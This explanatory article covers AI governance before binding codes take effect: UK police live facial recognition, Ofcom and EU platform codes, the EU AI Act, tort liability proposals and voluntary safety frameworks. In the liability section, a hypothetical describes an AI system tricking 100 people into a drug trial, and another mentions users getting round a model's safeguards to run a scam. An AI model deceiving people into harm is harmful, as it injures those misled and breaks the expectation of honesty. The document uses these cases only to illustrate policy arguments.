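# Governing AI between deployment and binding codes of practice: facial recognition, online platforms and generative AI

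## What the interim period is and how long it has lasted

Police forces and companies have usually put AI systems to use years before binding rules for those systems existed. British police began scanning crowds with facial recognition software in the mid-2010s, and as of December 2026 Parliament has not passed a law specifically for it. Social media companies used software to rank and remove posts for well over a decade before British or EU regulators had a code of practice to hold them to. For generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, enforceable EU rules came a little under four years after the launch of ChatGPT. In the meantime, regulators explained how older laws applied to these technologies, companies made public promises, and some of the people affected sued.

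The interim period runs from a technology's first real use until binding rules made for it become enforceable. Trials on the public count as real use. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates how organisations in the United Kingdom use personal data, took that view in *The use of live facial recognition technology by law enforcement* (2019), when some British police forces were still calling their facial recognition a trial. It warned forces that they had no excuse for lower standards because their trials involved real people.

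The words "made for it" matter because general law applied from the first day. British police need a policing purpose to scan faces, and the Data Protection Act 2018, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the Equality Act 2010 all apply to how they do it. In *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the UK government listed these laws and conceded that the resulting framework is "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand". In an interim period, therefore, general rules apply but fit the technology badly, and much of the argument is about the extent of the mismatch.

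The end of the interim period is hard to date because a rule becomes binding in stages. Lawmakers pass an act, its duties begin later, a regulator issues a code explaining them, and eventually the regulator may start to punish breaches. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, began in August 2025. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could enforce those duties only from 2 August 2026, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026), so for a year a developer could breach them without being fined by the Commission.

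Britain's rules for online platforms arrived in a similar way. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, writes the codes under the act and enforces it. Its first codes on illegal content came into force in March 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*. Platforms can block new copies of a known image by giving it a digital fingerprint, a technique called hash-matching, but the first codes did not specifically recommend using it against intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom consulted on such a measure in June 2025, and the government put it before Parliament in 2026, so victims of this abuse waited at least a year beyond March 2025 for a specific rule.

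Of these stages, enforceability is the most useful end point, because until then a company that ignores a rule risks little beyond its reputation. However, companies often start complying before they must, so this end point places some of a binding rule's effect inside the interim period, where it is easy to mistake for the effect of a voluntary rule.

### Degrees of legal force

Official documents about AI are not always binding. A regulator's opinion, for example, is a published view of how existing law applies, not an order. The ICO's opinion on live facial recognition is dated 31 October 2019. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows the Information Commissioner to issue opinions to the government, other bodies or the public, with or without a request. The ICO said this one might guide its enforcement, and the Commissioner kept the right to take a different view later. She also used the opinion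 to ask the government for a "statutory and binding code of practice" on the technology, which suggests that she saw limits to what an opinion could do.

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, first published its guidance on live facial recognition in March 2022 (*Live facial recognition*, 2022). The College wants it to bring consistency between forces and help them stay within the law. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, tells forces that they must follow the guidance, although it is a professional standard that Parliament did not enact.

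A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes, alone or with others, without being legally required to. Safety frameworks are voluntary commitments when no statute requires them. In them, AI developers describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A voluntary code combines the promises of several companies in one text. The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation began as a voluntary code in 2018. In June 2022, 34 signatories presented a stronger version, which had grown to 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, according to the European Commission. Each signatory decided which commitments to accept. Such a code may also lower the chance of a stricter law, whether or not its signatories want that.

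A binding code of practice has legal force because a statute requires people to follow it or take it into account, or treats following it as compliance with a duty. A requirement to take a code into account is weaker than a requirement to follow it. Under section 33 of the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012*, for example, police chiefs and local councils in England and Wales "must have regard to" the government's code on surveillance cameras. Breaking the code does not in itself make anyone liable, but a court may consider an authority's failure to have regard to it. Under the current text, the UK government's *Amended Surveillance Camera Code of Practice* (2021), an authority that departs from the code must have clear reasons and give them. Shops and other private camera operators can choose whether to adopt the code.

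British police have therefore worked under a binding code since 2013, when the government first published the surveillance camera code, but they have had no binding code made specifically for live facial recognition. The surveillance camera code also covers ordinary CCTV and number-plate readers. Under it, any use of facial recognition should be justified, proportionate and suitably validated, and a person should intervene before a decision is made against someone. The police are left to decide whom to look for and where. The Court of Appeal found in 2020 that the earlier version of the code gave no criteria for either decision.

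Ofcom's codes on illegal content carry more legal weight than the surveillance camera code. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a platform that takes all the relevant measures in a code counts in law as having met the corresponding duty. It may take other measures if it can show that they achieve equivalent compliance. Ignoring the code is again not an offence in itself, but a court must take any relevant provision into account, whereas the surveillance camera code only allows it to do so.

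The Online Safety Act requires platforms and search engines to take proportionate steps to protect users from illegal content, and Ofcom can fine a company that fails to do so up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. This duty, which underlies the code, is the strongest of the six degrees. The code matters in practice because following it is the safest way to avoid the fine.

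The EU's disinformation code gained force years after its signatories wrote it. On 13 February 2025 the European Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, endorsed it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. On 1 July 2025 it became a benchmark for judging whether the largest platforms were reducing the risks that the act requires them to reduce. Companies still choose whether to sign. This is a form of co-regulation, in which industry drafts or helps to draft rules that are backed by a statute and a regulator. The code falls somewhere between voluntary and binding, and lawyers could reasonably classify it as either.

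The order from opinion to fine is also rough because how much a weak document can achieve depends a good deal on the law behind it. An ICO opinion is not binding, but it interprets an act that is, so a police force that ignores the opinion may turn out to have broken the law, whereas a company that leaves a voluntary code may not have broken any law.

### How live facial recognition works

Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. British police also use retrospective facial recognition, which has its own problems, to search stored images for a suspect after a crime. They run more than 25,000 of these searches a month on the national database alone. LFR has drawn more legal argument because it processes the face of everyone who walks past, nearly all of whom are of no interest to the police.

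London's Metropolitan Police Service (the Met) has used LFR since 2016. Two people challenged its policy of September 2024 by judicial review, a court case about whether a public body acted within the law, which leaves aside whether its policy is wise. The judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, described the process, on which both sides agreed:

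1. Officers choose the watchlist, the set of face images against which the system will compare passers-by. The software measures the features of each face and expresses them as a set of numbers, the biometric template.
2. Cameras film a public place. The system can produce reliable face images only within a "Zone of Recognition", which is generally smaller than the area the camera sees.
3. The software makes a template of each face that passes through this zone and compares it with the templates on the watchlist. The comparison yields a similarity score.
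4. If the score exceeds a number that the police have set in advance, the match threshold, the system sends officers an alert. It blurs the faces of everyone else on the operator's screen.
5. A specially trained officer looks at the two images, decides whether the match is plausible and, if it is, whether to do anything about it.
6. The system immediately deletes the template of anyone who caused no alert. The Met deletes the watchlist within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the camera footage within 31 days.

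A higher threshold in step four reduces the number of innocent people stopped but increases the number of wanted people missed. Hertfordshire Constabulary's deployment log, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), records that officers used a threshold of 0.64 at a music festival on 23 May 2026, with 559 images of people wanted on warrants and 128 of "high level suspects" on their lists. That figure means little for other software, because each product has its own scale.

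The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the facial recognition algorithm that the Met and South Wales Police were using. At the settings the police chose, it had an 89 per cent chance of recognising a person on the watchlist who walked past. With 10,000 images on the watchlist, the chance of a false alert was at worst 1 in 6,000 for each person who walked past. The UK government reports that forces' false alert rates have been far lower in practice, and that the laboratory found no statistically significant difference by age, gender or ethnicity at those settings.

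Step five, an officer's check, is supposed to catch the remaining false alerts. It can prevent a wrongful arrest but still leave an innocent person having to prove their identity in the street. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Holgate and Farbey record that the officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints.

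Each step contains a setting that someone has to choose, and during the interim period the police force itself has mostly made that choice. The Met's 2024 policy is quite specific on some points. It defines a "crime hotspot", one of the places where officers may use LFR, as an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across that ranks in the top quarter of its police district for crime or for the rate at which crime is rising. The Met wrote this definition and can change it. A statutory code would take some of these choices away from the force that operates the cameras.

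### Dates and durations

Sources disagree even on when police began using live facial recognition (LFR). The BBC's *Download festival* (2015) reported that Leicestershire Police scanned some 90,000 people at the Download music festival in June 2015 and compared them with a database of offenders who target festivals across Europe. The EFF, an American digital rights group, calls this the first known use of LFR at an outdoor public event in the UK. The Met began using it in 2016. But *Live facial recognition*, written for the College of Policing by Inspector Karl Roberts of South Wales Police, dates the first police use in England and Wales to the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where Roberts's force was in charge. The dates may differ because the sources draw the line between police use and a test in different places. The 2015 and 2016 uses should still count, because both forces used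 the software on members of the public.

The table gives the main dates in each field. Where no binding rules specific to the technology are in force, the interim period is counted up to 5 December 2026.

| Field | Counted from | Counted to | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFR | Leicestershire Police at Download festival, June 2015 | Still open | Nearly 11½ years |
| LFR | The Met's first use, 2016 | Still open | About 10 years |
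| LFR | South Wales Police in Cardiff, June 2017 | Still open | 9½ years |
| LFR | Information Commissioner's call for a binding code, 31 October 2019 | Government's promise of one, 4 November 2026 | 7 years |
| Platforms (EU) | First disinformation code, 2018 | Benchmark under the Digital Services Act, 1 July 2025 | About 7 years |
| Platforms (Britain) | Government White Paper on online harms, April 2019 | First Ofcom codes in force, March 2025 | 5 years 11 months |
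| Generative AI (EU) | Launch of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Duties on general-purpose models begin, August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| Generative AI (EU) | Launch of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Enforcement powers begin, 2 August 2026 | 3 years 8 months |

These lengths are counted from different kinds of starting point. The rows for platforms begin with a code or a White Paper (a government's formal statement of the laws it plans), because by then the technology had been in use for years. Counted from Facebook's launch in 2004, as the definition strictly requires, Britain's interim period for social media lasted about 21 years. The rows for generative AI begin with ChatGPT, the product that made it famous, although its maker, OpenAI, had already given developers access to an earlier model, GPT-3, in 2020. Starting from that release would add more than two years.

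The short period for generative AI is also partly due to luck. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models to a bill they were already considering. It took five years and three months to get from that proposal to enforceable rules, and five years and eleven months to get from Britain's White Paper to Ofcom's first codes, so the two legislatures worked at much the same pace. They differed in how long the technology had been in use when they began, but two cases are too few to show that governments have become quicker to begin.

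The British government did not open a consultation on a new legal framework for LFR until 4 December 2025, when use of the technology had already spread well beyond the early trials. Thirteen forces had used it by November 2025, and the Met had mounted fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, after generally relying on moveable ones in earlier deployments. The consultation closed on 12 February 2026, and the government published its response in November 2026 in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

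The promise came on 4 November 2026, seven years and four days after the Commissioner's request. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office announced a specific law, a new watchdog and a legal code of practice that all forces would have to obey. On 17 November, in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was still waiting for the government to lay its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. The Home Office intends to write the code in consultation with the watchdog, which does not yet exist. Even after Parliament passes the bill, someone will have to set up the watchdog and draft the code before police forces have binding rules specific to LFR.

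## The case for managing without new binding rules at first

Governments sometimes leave a new technology without its own rules because nobody gets round to writing them, but some ministers, lawyers and AI developers have defended the delay as good policy. Some hold that existing law is enough while a technology is young, as long as regulators explain it and courts test it. Others see gaps in existing law and want companies to fill them with public promises, which lawmakers can later turn into statute. Few people in either camp oppose binding rules permanently, and both camps think lawmakers will write better rules if they wait.

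### Existing law, explained and tested

Britain relied on existing law for LFR until the government opened its consultation in December 2025. Ministers had made the general argument for this approach in the White Paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields, with no new statutory duty to do so: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of contesting decisions.

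Ministers argued that legislating at once might burden businesses, hold back innovation and reduce the government's "ability to respond quickly and in a proportionate way" as the technology changed. The last concern should matter to people who care mainly about safety, because Parliament can take years to correct a rule that turns out to regulate the wrong thing. The EU's late additions to the AI Act give this concern some support, although lawmakers could make them quickly only because a bill was already under way.

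The White Paper did allow for a later law. After an initial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", the government expected to require regulators to have due regard to the principles. It would not legislate if monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles well enough without a legal duty.

For LFR, the most developed version of this view comes from a law lecturer at Brunel University of London. Gikay (2023), in *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, argued for an incremental approach with four ingredients:

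- **Sectoralism:** each sector has its own rules and its own regulator, instead of one law for all AI.
- **Reliance on existing law:** officials and judges look for an answer in the law they have before anyone proposes a new one.
- **Evidence:** lawmakers respond to actual harm and not to conjecture about it.
- **Flexibility:** the government prefers instruments that it can change quickly, such as secondary legislation, national guidance and police policies, to acts of Parliament.

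On this approach, Parliament should pass a new statute only if a risk has proved real and the smaller steps have failed to deal with it. The courts split on whether live facial recognition had reached that point. In 2019 the Divisional Court held that the technology was new but needed no new law, and the Court of Appeal disagreed a year later.

Gikay's best example of applying an old law is the Equality Act 2010, which obliges public bodies to take positive steps against discrimination before anyone complains of it. The Court of Appeal applied this duty when it found that South Wales Police had not done enough to check its software for bias. American regulators likewise apply credit laws that Congress passed long before anyone used machine learning to assess borrowers. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Conduent Business Services $1.1 million because its automated reports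 contained errors about more than a million people. The old law covered the new practice, but the fine came to about a dollar per person, which is unlikely to deter anyone.

According to Gikay, a passer-by whose face the police have scanned would probably lose a claim for misuse of private information, because courts have so far required someone to have disclosed the information. Under data protection law, people who lose control of their data get no compensation unless they prove damage or distress. The Human Rights Act offers a better basis for a claim, and a person whom the police wrongly detained could sue for negligence. Gikay fairly points out that data protection claims are hard to win whatever the technology. But relying on existing law depends on people bringing cases, and that law gives most passers-by little reason to bring one.

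Cases and trials are supposed to supply facts that lawmakers lack at the start. The Court of Appeal, for instance, ruled on what South Wales Police had done and declined to rule on a future in which cameras track people across the whole country. But facts do not settle every argument. Two independent researchers, Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray, studied six of the Met's deployments between 2016 and 2019. Only eight of 42 matches were correct, a success rate of 19 per cent that opponents of LFR often quote. Gikay prefers to count the people whom officers stopped. Officers dismissed 16 of the matches themselves and stopped 22 people, of whom eight were wanted and 14 were not. Gikay considers this a good result for public safety. Someone else could consider it a bad one because of those 14 people, since the disagreement is about how many innocent people the police may stop to find one who is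 wanted.

Under the incremental approach, Gikay still wanted a national rule reserving LFR for serious offences, and limits on where and when police could use it, with particular care around schools and places of worship. More controversially, Gikay thought the police were giving too much public warning. Eight Met deployments in 2022 produced 26 correct alerts, whereas eight between April and June 2023 scanned about 97,000 faces and produced five. Wanted people may have been avoiding the cameras, though Gikay conceded that the size of the crowd or the watchlist could also explain the fall. Gikay proposed using LFR in secret more often, with a court's approval.

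Gikay also acknowledged that the approach needs an existing rule to build on. No such rule required companies that develop facial recognition software to meet standards on bias, explainability or auditing, so Gikay accepted that a major new law would be more fitting there.

The main objection is that regulators often lack the powers to enforce old law in a new field. Charlesworth, Fotheringham and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper*, argued that the government's plan would not equip regulators to enforce its principles and would leave in place the "complex patchwork of legal requirements" that ministers themselves had complained of. The government's answer was the duty it expected to introduce later, which would strengthen regulators' mandate and still let them use their judgement, but ministers set no date for it.

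In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026), Gikay argued that a ban or moratorium on LFR would have deprived the police of years of experience, including more than 900 arrests of wanted people in a single year and two independent audits of the software's fairness. This is a good argument against a ban, but a weaker one against the binding code that the Information Commissioner asked for in 2019, because the police could have gone on using LFR and gathering the same evidence under such a code.

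In 2023 Gikay thought secondary legislation or local policies could make the changes he wanted. By 2026 he too was recommending an act of Parliament, with detailed rules under it, an independent oversight body and outside approval for some deployments. Supporters of the incremental approach could see this as its last stage, while critics could see it as a sign that the smaller steps had not been enough.

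### Liability in place of safety rules

Generative AI has no equivalent of the police force whose policies a court can review, so writers who want to rely on the courts look to tort law, which lets people sue those who have harmed them. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should fill gaps until regulators have meaningful powers over frontier AI. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that it should remain the main instrument even after regulators have those powers.

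Weil, an American law professor, starts by noting that a developer keeps the profit from a risky model while strangers bear much of the risk. A regulator that prescribes safety measures has to guess in advance what will work, and it usually understands the models less well than their developers do. Liability lets the developer choose the measures and makes it pay if people are harmed. A jury also has the advantage of judging after a particular system has failed in a particular way.

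In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil does not believe that current law achieves this, because a claimant relying on negligence has to prove that the developer left out a well-established precaution. If OpenAI runs all the usual tests before a release and someone then gets round the safeguards to operate a huge internet scam, a court is unlikely to hold OpenAI liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards might fail. Similarly, a court hearing a road accident case asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the journey was worth the risk. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers must pay for the resulting harm however careful they were.

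That still leaves catastrophes so large that they would bankrupt the developer or leave no working court to sue in. Weil proposes charging developers for such risks earlier, through punitive damages in cases that look like near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial tricks 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. Suppose the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so each of the 100 people would also receive $20 million in punitive damages.

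In this example the punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary ones. Weil acknowledges that American courts have been reluctant to award high multiples and normally require malice or recklessness. The scheme also depends on small failures happening much more often than large ones. If a developer and its insurers can pay at most *M* for one incident, and *n* near misses occur for every catastrophe, the damages can account for a catastrophe costing up to *n* × *M*. That limit is high if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, but if there are only ten, Weil expects that developers would have too little reason to guard against the worst outcomes.

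Critics, including van der Merwe and his co-authors, worry that courts develop the law too slowly to keep up with AI. Weil largely agrees, and wants legislators to establish strict liability and punitive damages in advance, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. Weil would also require developers to buy insurance in proportion to how dangerous their models might be. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise the money itself could not release its model. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) lists the same three proposals for a talk Weil gave in February 2026.

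Weil therefore only partly supports the view that existing law is enough. He wants governments to manage without most prescriptive safety rules, but he also wants a statute that decides who pays for harm. Even that statute would not cover every harm. For example, nobody could bring a tort claim because an AI system had spread misinformation during an election.

### Promises as a first draft of the law

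Other defenders of waiting accept that existing law leaves gaps and want companies to start filling them voluntarily. The UK government tried to organise this with its *Interim code of practice on terrorist content and activity online* (2020). It had promised two voluntary codes, one on terrorism and one on child sexual abuse, to cover the time before a regulator could issue its own. The terrorism code asked platforms, among other things, to match uploads against shared lists of known terrorist material, stop search boxes from suggesting terrorist terms, and let users appeal if a platform removed a lawful post.

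The government wanted the interim codes to reduce harm straight away, but also to prepare the companies that adopted them for the coming law and to let the regulator draw on those companies' experience when it wrote the binding codes. The interim codes had to serve for a little over four years, until Ofcom's first codes on illegal content came into force.

Academics use the term soft law for documents of this kind, which set expectations that governments do not directly enforce. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI needed soft law because of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to develop faster than the rules for it. AI also cuts across industries and agencies, and some of its risks fall under no existing regulator. Soft law can cover all of these and apply across several countries. The bodies that write it can revise it quickly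 and try several versions at the same time.

Marchant, who teaches law at Arizona State University, predicted that there would be no comprehensive regulation of AI "for some time". The European Commission proposed such regulation only two years later, although it could not enforce the part on general-purpose models until August 2026. Marchant also quoted a House of Lords committee that had recommended an ethical code for AI in 2018. The committee thought the code "could provide the basis for statutory regulation" in time, if that proved necessary.

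Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, has described the route to statute in more detail. He starts with the if-then commitment, which *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) defines as a promise that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place. If the protections are not ready, the developer delays releasing the model or stops developing it.

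One of his examples concerns chemical and biological weapons. The commitment applies if a model could give a malicious person without expert knowledge a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent such a person from getting the advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. Until a model comes near that capability, the developer has to do little more than test for it. People can therefore agree on the same promise whether they expect the danger soon or never, which is much of its appeal while lawmakers cannot agree on the risk.

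Karnofsky expected such promises to turn into law in four steps:

1. Developers publish if-then commitments, and governments and independent groups publish their own suggestions.
2. Developers try to keep the commitments, find out which tests and protections work, and revise the rest.
3. Standards bodies turn the practices that work into formal industry standards, and outside auditors check whether developers follow them.
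4. Lawmakers make the proven practices compulsory, including for developers that never promised anything.

In September 2024, Karnofsky thought the last step might be possible after "two or so years". In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), he explicitly borrows the approach from the software industry's habit of releasing a product early and improving it in use.

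Several people who make this case have ties that readers should know about. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and joined the company himself in January 2025. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) disclosed that the Charles Koch Foundation had funded the project behind their collection of articles on soft law for AI. AI developers have an obvious interest in a theory that lets them draft the initial version of their own regulation, though these ties don't make the arguments wrong.

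### When a promise becomes expensive

One objection to soft law is that companies will drop their promises when keeping them costs too much. Marchant did not dispute this weakness. The "good guys" comply while others ignore it, the wording is often too vague for anyone to check compliance, and a company can use a code to look responsible while changing nothing. But he argued that other bodies can enforce what governments do not. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a code, as some did with nanotechnology, and business partners can insist on certification. Funders and academic journals can set conditions, and consumer protection agencies can act against deceptive business practices. *How soft law is used in AI governance* presented a database of soft law programmes, which Gutierrez and Marchant hoped would show how and when soft law works best.

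More recently, Marchant has proposed tying soft law to liability. His article *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, listed by the *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science and Technology*, is addressed to American states. As the title suggests, companies would gain some protection from lawsuits by following a private standard, which would give them a strong reason to adopt one. Weil wants nearly the opposite. He would make developers pay even when they had followed the best practices of the day, because those practices may not be good enough.

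Karnofsky was blunter, writing in 2024 that nobody should expect promises to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities", and that in the long run the framework would need regulation and probably international agreement. He also suggested an escape clause that would let a developer stop keeping its commitments if a less careful rival was about to overtake it.

Anthropic's policy became a test of this reasoning in February 2026, when the company replaced some of its firm commitments with public goals on which it would grade its own progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had abandoned, among other things, a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky (2026), who had led the rewriting, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the commitments had never needed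 to be unbreakable. He said they were meant to push companies to work on protections, through fear of embarrassment if nothing else, and to give lawmakers tested practices to draw on. He also wrote that rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can tie a company to measures that turn out not to help safety.

This applies the White Paper's argument against early statutes to companies' promises. It is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal. A promise that a company may rewrite when it becomes inconvenient can still serve as a draft of the law, but it cannot constrain the company as a law would in the meantime. The interim codes and Marchant's "governance gap" both rest on the assumption that somebody would provide that constraint.

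It was also hard to tell whether the "if" had been met. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either, and slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and finished after more powerful models had come out. The company added the protections anyway as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking governments and other developers to act. Karnofsky's route needs tests clear enough for lawmakers to base a rule on, and in this case they were not available.

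Companies can revise these documents quickly, which Marchant counts as an advantage. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0 (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). Few legislatures could amend a law that quickly. But a company can also weaken its policy just as fast.

### What each view predicts

These arguments are useful only if events could show them to be wrong. The table sets out what should have happened in the interim periods for LFR, online platforms and generative AI if each claim is right. It lists the two claims about promises separately because a promise may fail to protect anyone at the time and still shape a later law.

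| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law is enough at first | Police forces and companies change what they do soon after a regulator's opinion or a judgment; people who suffer harm have a workable claim | Little changes after the opinion or judgment; the same legal gap stays open for years |
| Liability can do most of the work | Developers add safeguards or delay releases because they or their insurers expect to pay | Claims fail because the developer followed common practice, or end in payments that change nothing |
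| Promises can bridge the gap | Companies keep the expensive promises as well as the cheap ones, and their rivals make similar ones | Companies weaken a promise once it starts to cost them money or time |
| Promises become the draft of the law | Statutes require practices that companies tried first, and extend them to companies that had promised nothing | Statutes ignore the promises, or no statute comes |

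The last claim is the hardest to test. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after September 2023, and that these became a foundation for regulation in several places. Karnofsky hoped for this, but companies would also welcome a law that required only what they were already doing. He hoped that if political will was strong, lawmakers would treat voluntary practices as a minimum, but thought that if it was weak, those practices might be the best anyone could get.

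A theory that fits either result explains little, so it helps to judge this one by a stricter standard. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that the law should require more of developers than they would require of themselves. By that standard, a statute that only copies the companies' promises would be at best a partial success.

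## The case for binding rules first

Critics of waiting want binding rules much earlier, but they disagree about what should happen until those rules exist. Some would let use continue while lawmakers work faster, and others want it to stop until there is a law. Both groups complain about the same legal gap, but most arguments against a pause apply only to the second group and don't weaken the case for legislating soon. The disagreement is clearest over live facial recognition (LFR), which British regulators, lawyers and campaigners have argued about for years.

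### Legislating soon or stopping first

The Information Commissioner called for a binding code in 2019 but did not ask the police to stop using LFR in the meantime. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026) also argued for binding rules without calling for a pause. He did not think self-regulation could protect human rights. He wanted Parliament to make it an offence to use such technology unless the user met conditions set out in a statute and its codes, much as the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 does for other surveillance. A new regulator would approve high-risk uses in advance and could tell a force to stop, if necessary by seeking an injunction.

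JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, also wanted a law that bans police use of these technologies unless certain conditions are met. Officers would have to be preventing or detecting serious harm, have reasonable suspicion connected to the particular deployment, and get independent approval before using LFR. JUSTICE asked for a pause only in the planned roll-out of 40 LFR vans until the government's consultation ended, so forces could have kept using the equipment they already had.

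Liberty, a human rights group, goes further, calling for the Met to pause its use of LFR until a law is in place. Its director, Akiko Hart, was responding to the Met's announcement in June 2026 that it would put dozens of fixed cameras in central London (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). In 2022 the Ryder Review, which the barrister Matthew Ryder led for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had also recommended that the police suspend LFR until there was a new legal framework with a binding code. The Information Commissioner had asked for much the same code, but would have let the police use LFR in the meantime.

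Some groups want a pause because they want a ban. In its response to the consultation, Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, asked for a law prohibiting LFR, or at least one as strict as the EU's AI Act. Privacy International, another campaign group, wants a permanent ban on certain uses. A group that wants a ban loses nothing if a pause lasts ten years, but Liberty and Ryder need lawmakers to use the time well.

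The EU has come closest to putting binding rules first. The AI Act generally prohibits the police from identifying people in public in real time, with narrow exceptions. Webster, interviewed in *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* (O'Sullivan, 2026), cited a finding by the EU's rights agency that member states must also pass their own legislation if they want to use LFR. Police in an EU country therefore may not use LFR until their parliament legislates, while police in Britain may use it without new legislation.

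### Why the order matters

One argument for binding rules is that Parliament, rather than the police, should decide how LFR is used. People in Britain do not normally have to identify themselves to the police unless officers suspect them of something. Big Brother Watch argues that LFR reverses this principle by checking everyone who walks past. Parliament passed specific laws on police use of fingerprints and DNA, but for LFR the police rely on general common law powers and write their own policies, so unelected officers decide how much intrusion an arrest justifies.

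The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, answers that about 80 per cent of Londoners support its use of live facial recognition. This is relevant, but people who want the police to catch sex offenders have not necessarily agreed to a particular watchlist or to cameras on a particular street. Even a quite permissive statute might meet this objection, because voters can remove the people who passed it.

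Critics also object that under Gikay's incremental approach, someone has to suffer harm before lawmakers respond. Shaun Thompson, whom officers questioned after a false match, had not agreed to help the police learn about their software. Most passers-by would also struggle to win compensation under existing law. Webster's proposals would require independent evaluation of a technology before a force adopts it, so that some of the learning happens earlier.

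The weight of this burden depends on what counts as harm. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the Met's cameras and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met reported one false alert, after which officers spoke to the person and let them go. The pilot did very little harm if only mistakes count, but if the scan itself counts, the police intruded on about 2,700 people for each arrest. More trials will not show which measure is right, and that is a good reason for Parliament to decide.

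Another argument is that lawmakers have less freedom once a practice has spread. Police forces buy vans, train officers and publish arrest figures, and ministers then have to justify taking away a working tool. While the Home Office was still consulting on a new law, the Home Secretary announced the largest roll-out of live facial recognition so far and a fivefold increase in vans. Big Brother Watch reported widespread concern that the expansion was a "fait accompli". JUSTICE complained that another government bill already gave the police access to driving licence photographs, an issue the consultation was supposed to cover.

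Gikay's 2026 defence of live facial recognition (LFR) illustrates entrenchment, since it relied on arrests that the police could make only because nobody had stopped them from using LFR. Those arrests are still a legitimate reason to keep it. Entrenchment does damage only where Parliament would have refused a practice at the start but now finds it too awkward to remove.

Trials often entrench a practice. After the Croydon pilot, the Met decided to put the same kind of cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, without waiting for the promised law. In November 2026, 100 of its officers were trying out handheld facial recognition on London's streets, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). Scotland's biometrics commissioner noted that the English Premier League is giving the Met £3.42 million to try LFR at football matches (O'Sullivan, 2026). Trials also have the same consequences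 as ordinary operations for the people police stop. One of the people arrested in the Croydon pilot, a registered sex offender, went to prison for two years.

### Scotland's code

Scotland's binding code on biometric data took effect in November 2022, before Police Scotland had used live facial recognition on the public. As of October 2026, the force still had not used it. Scotland is therefore the closest Britain has to a test of writing the rules before deployment.

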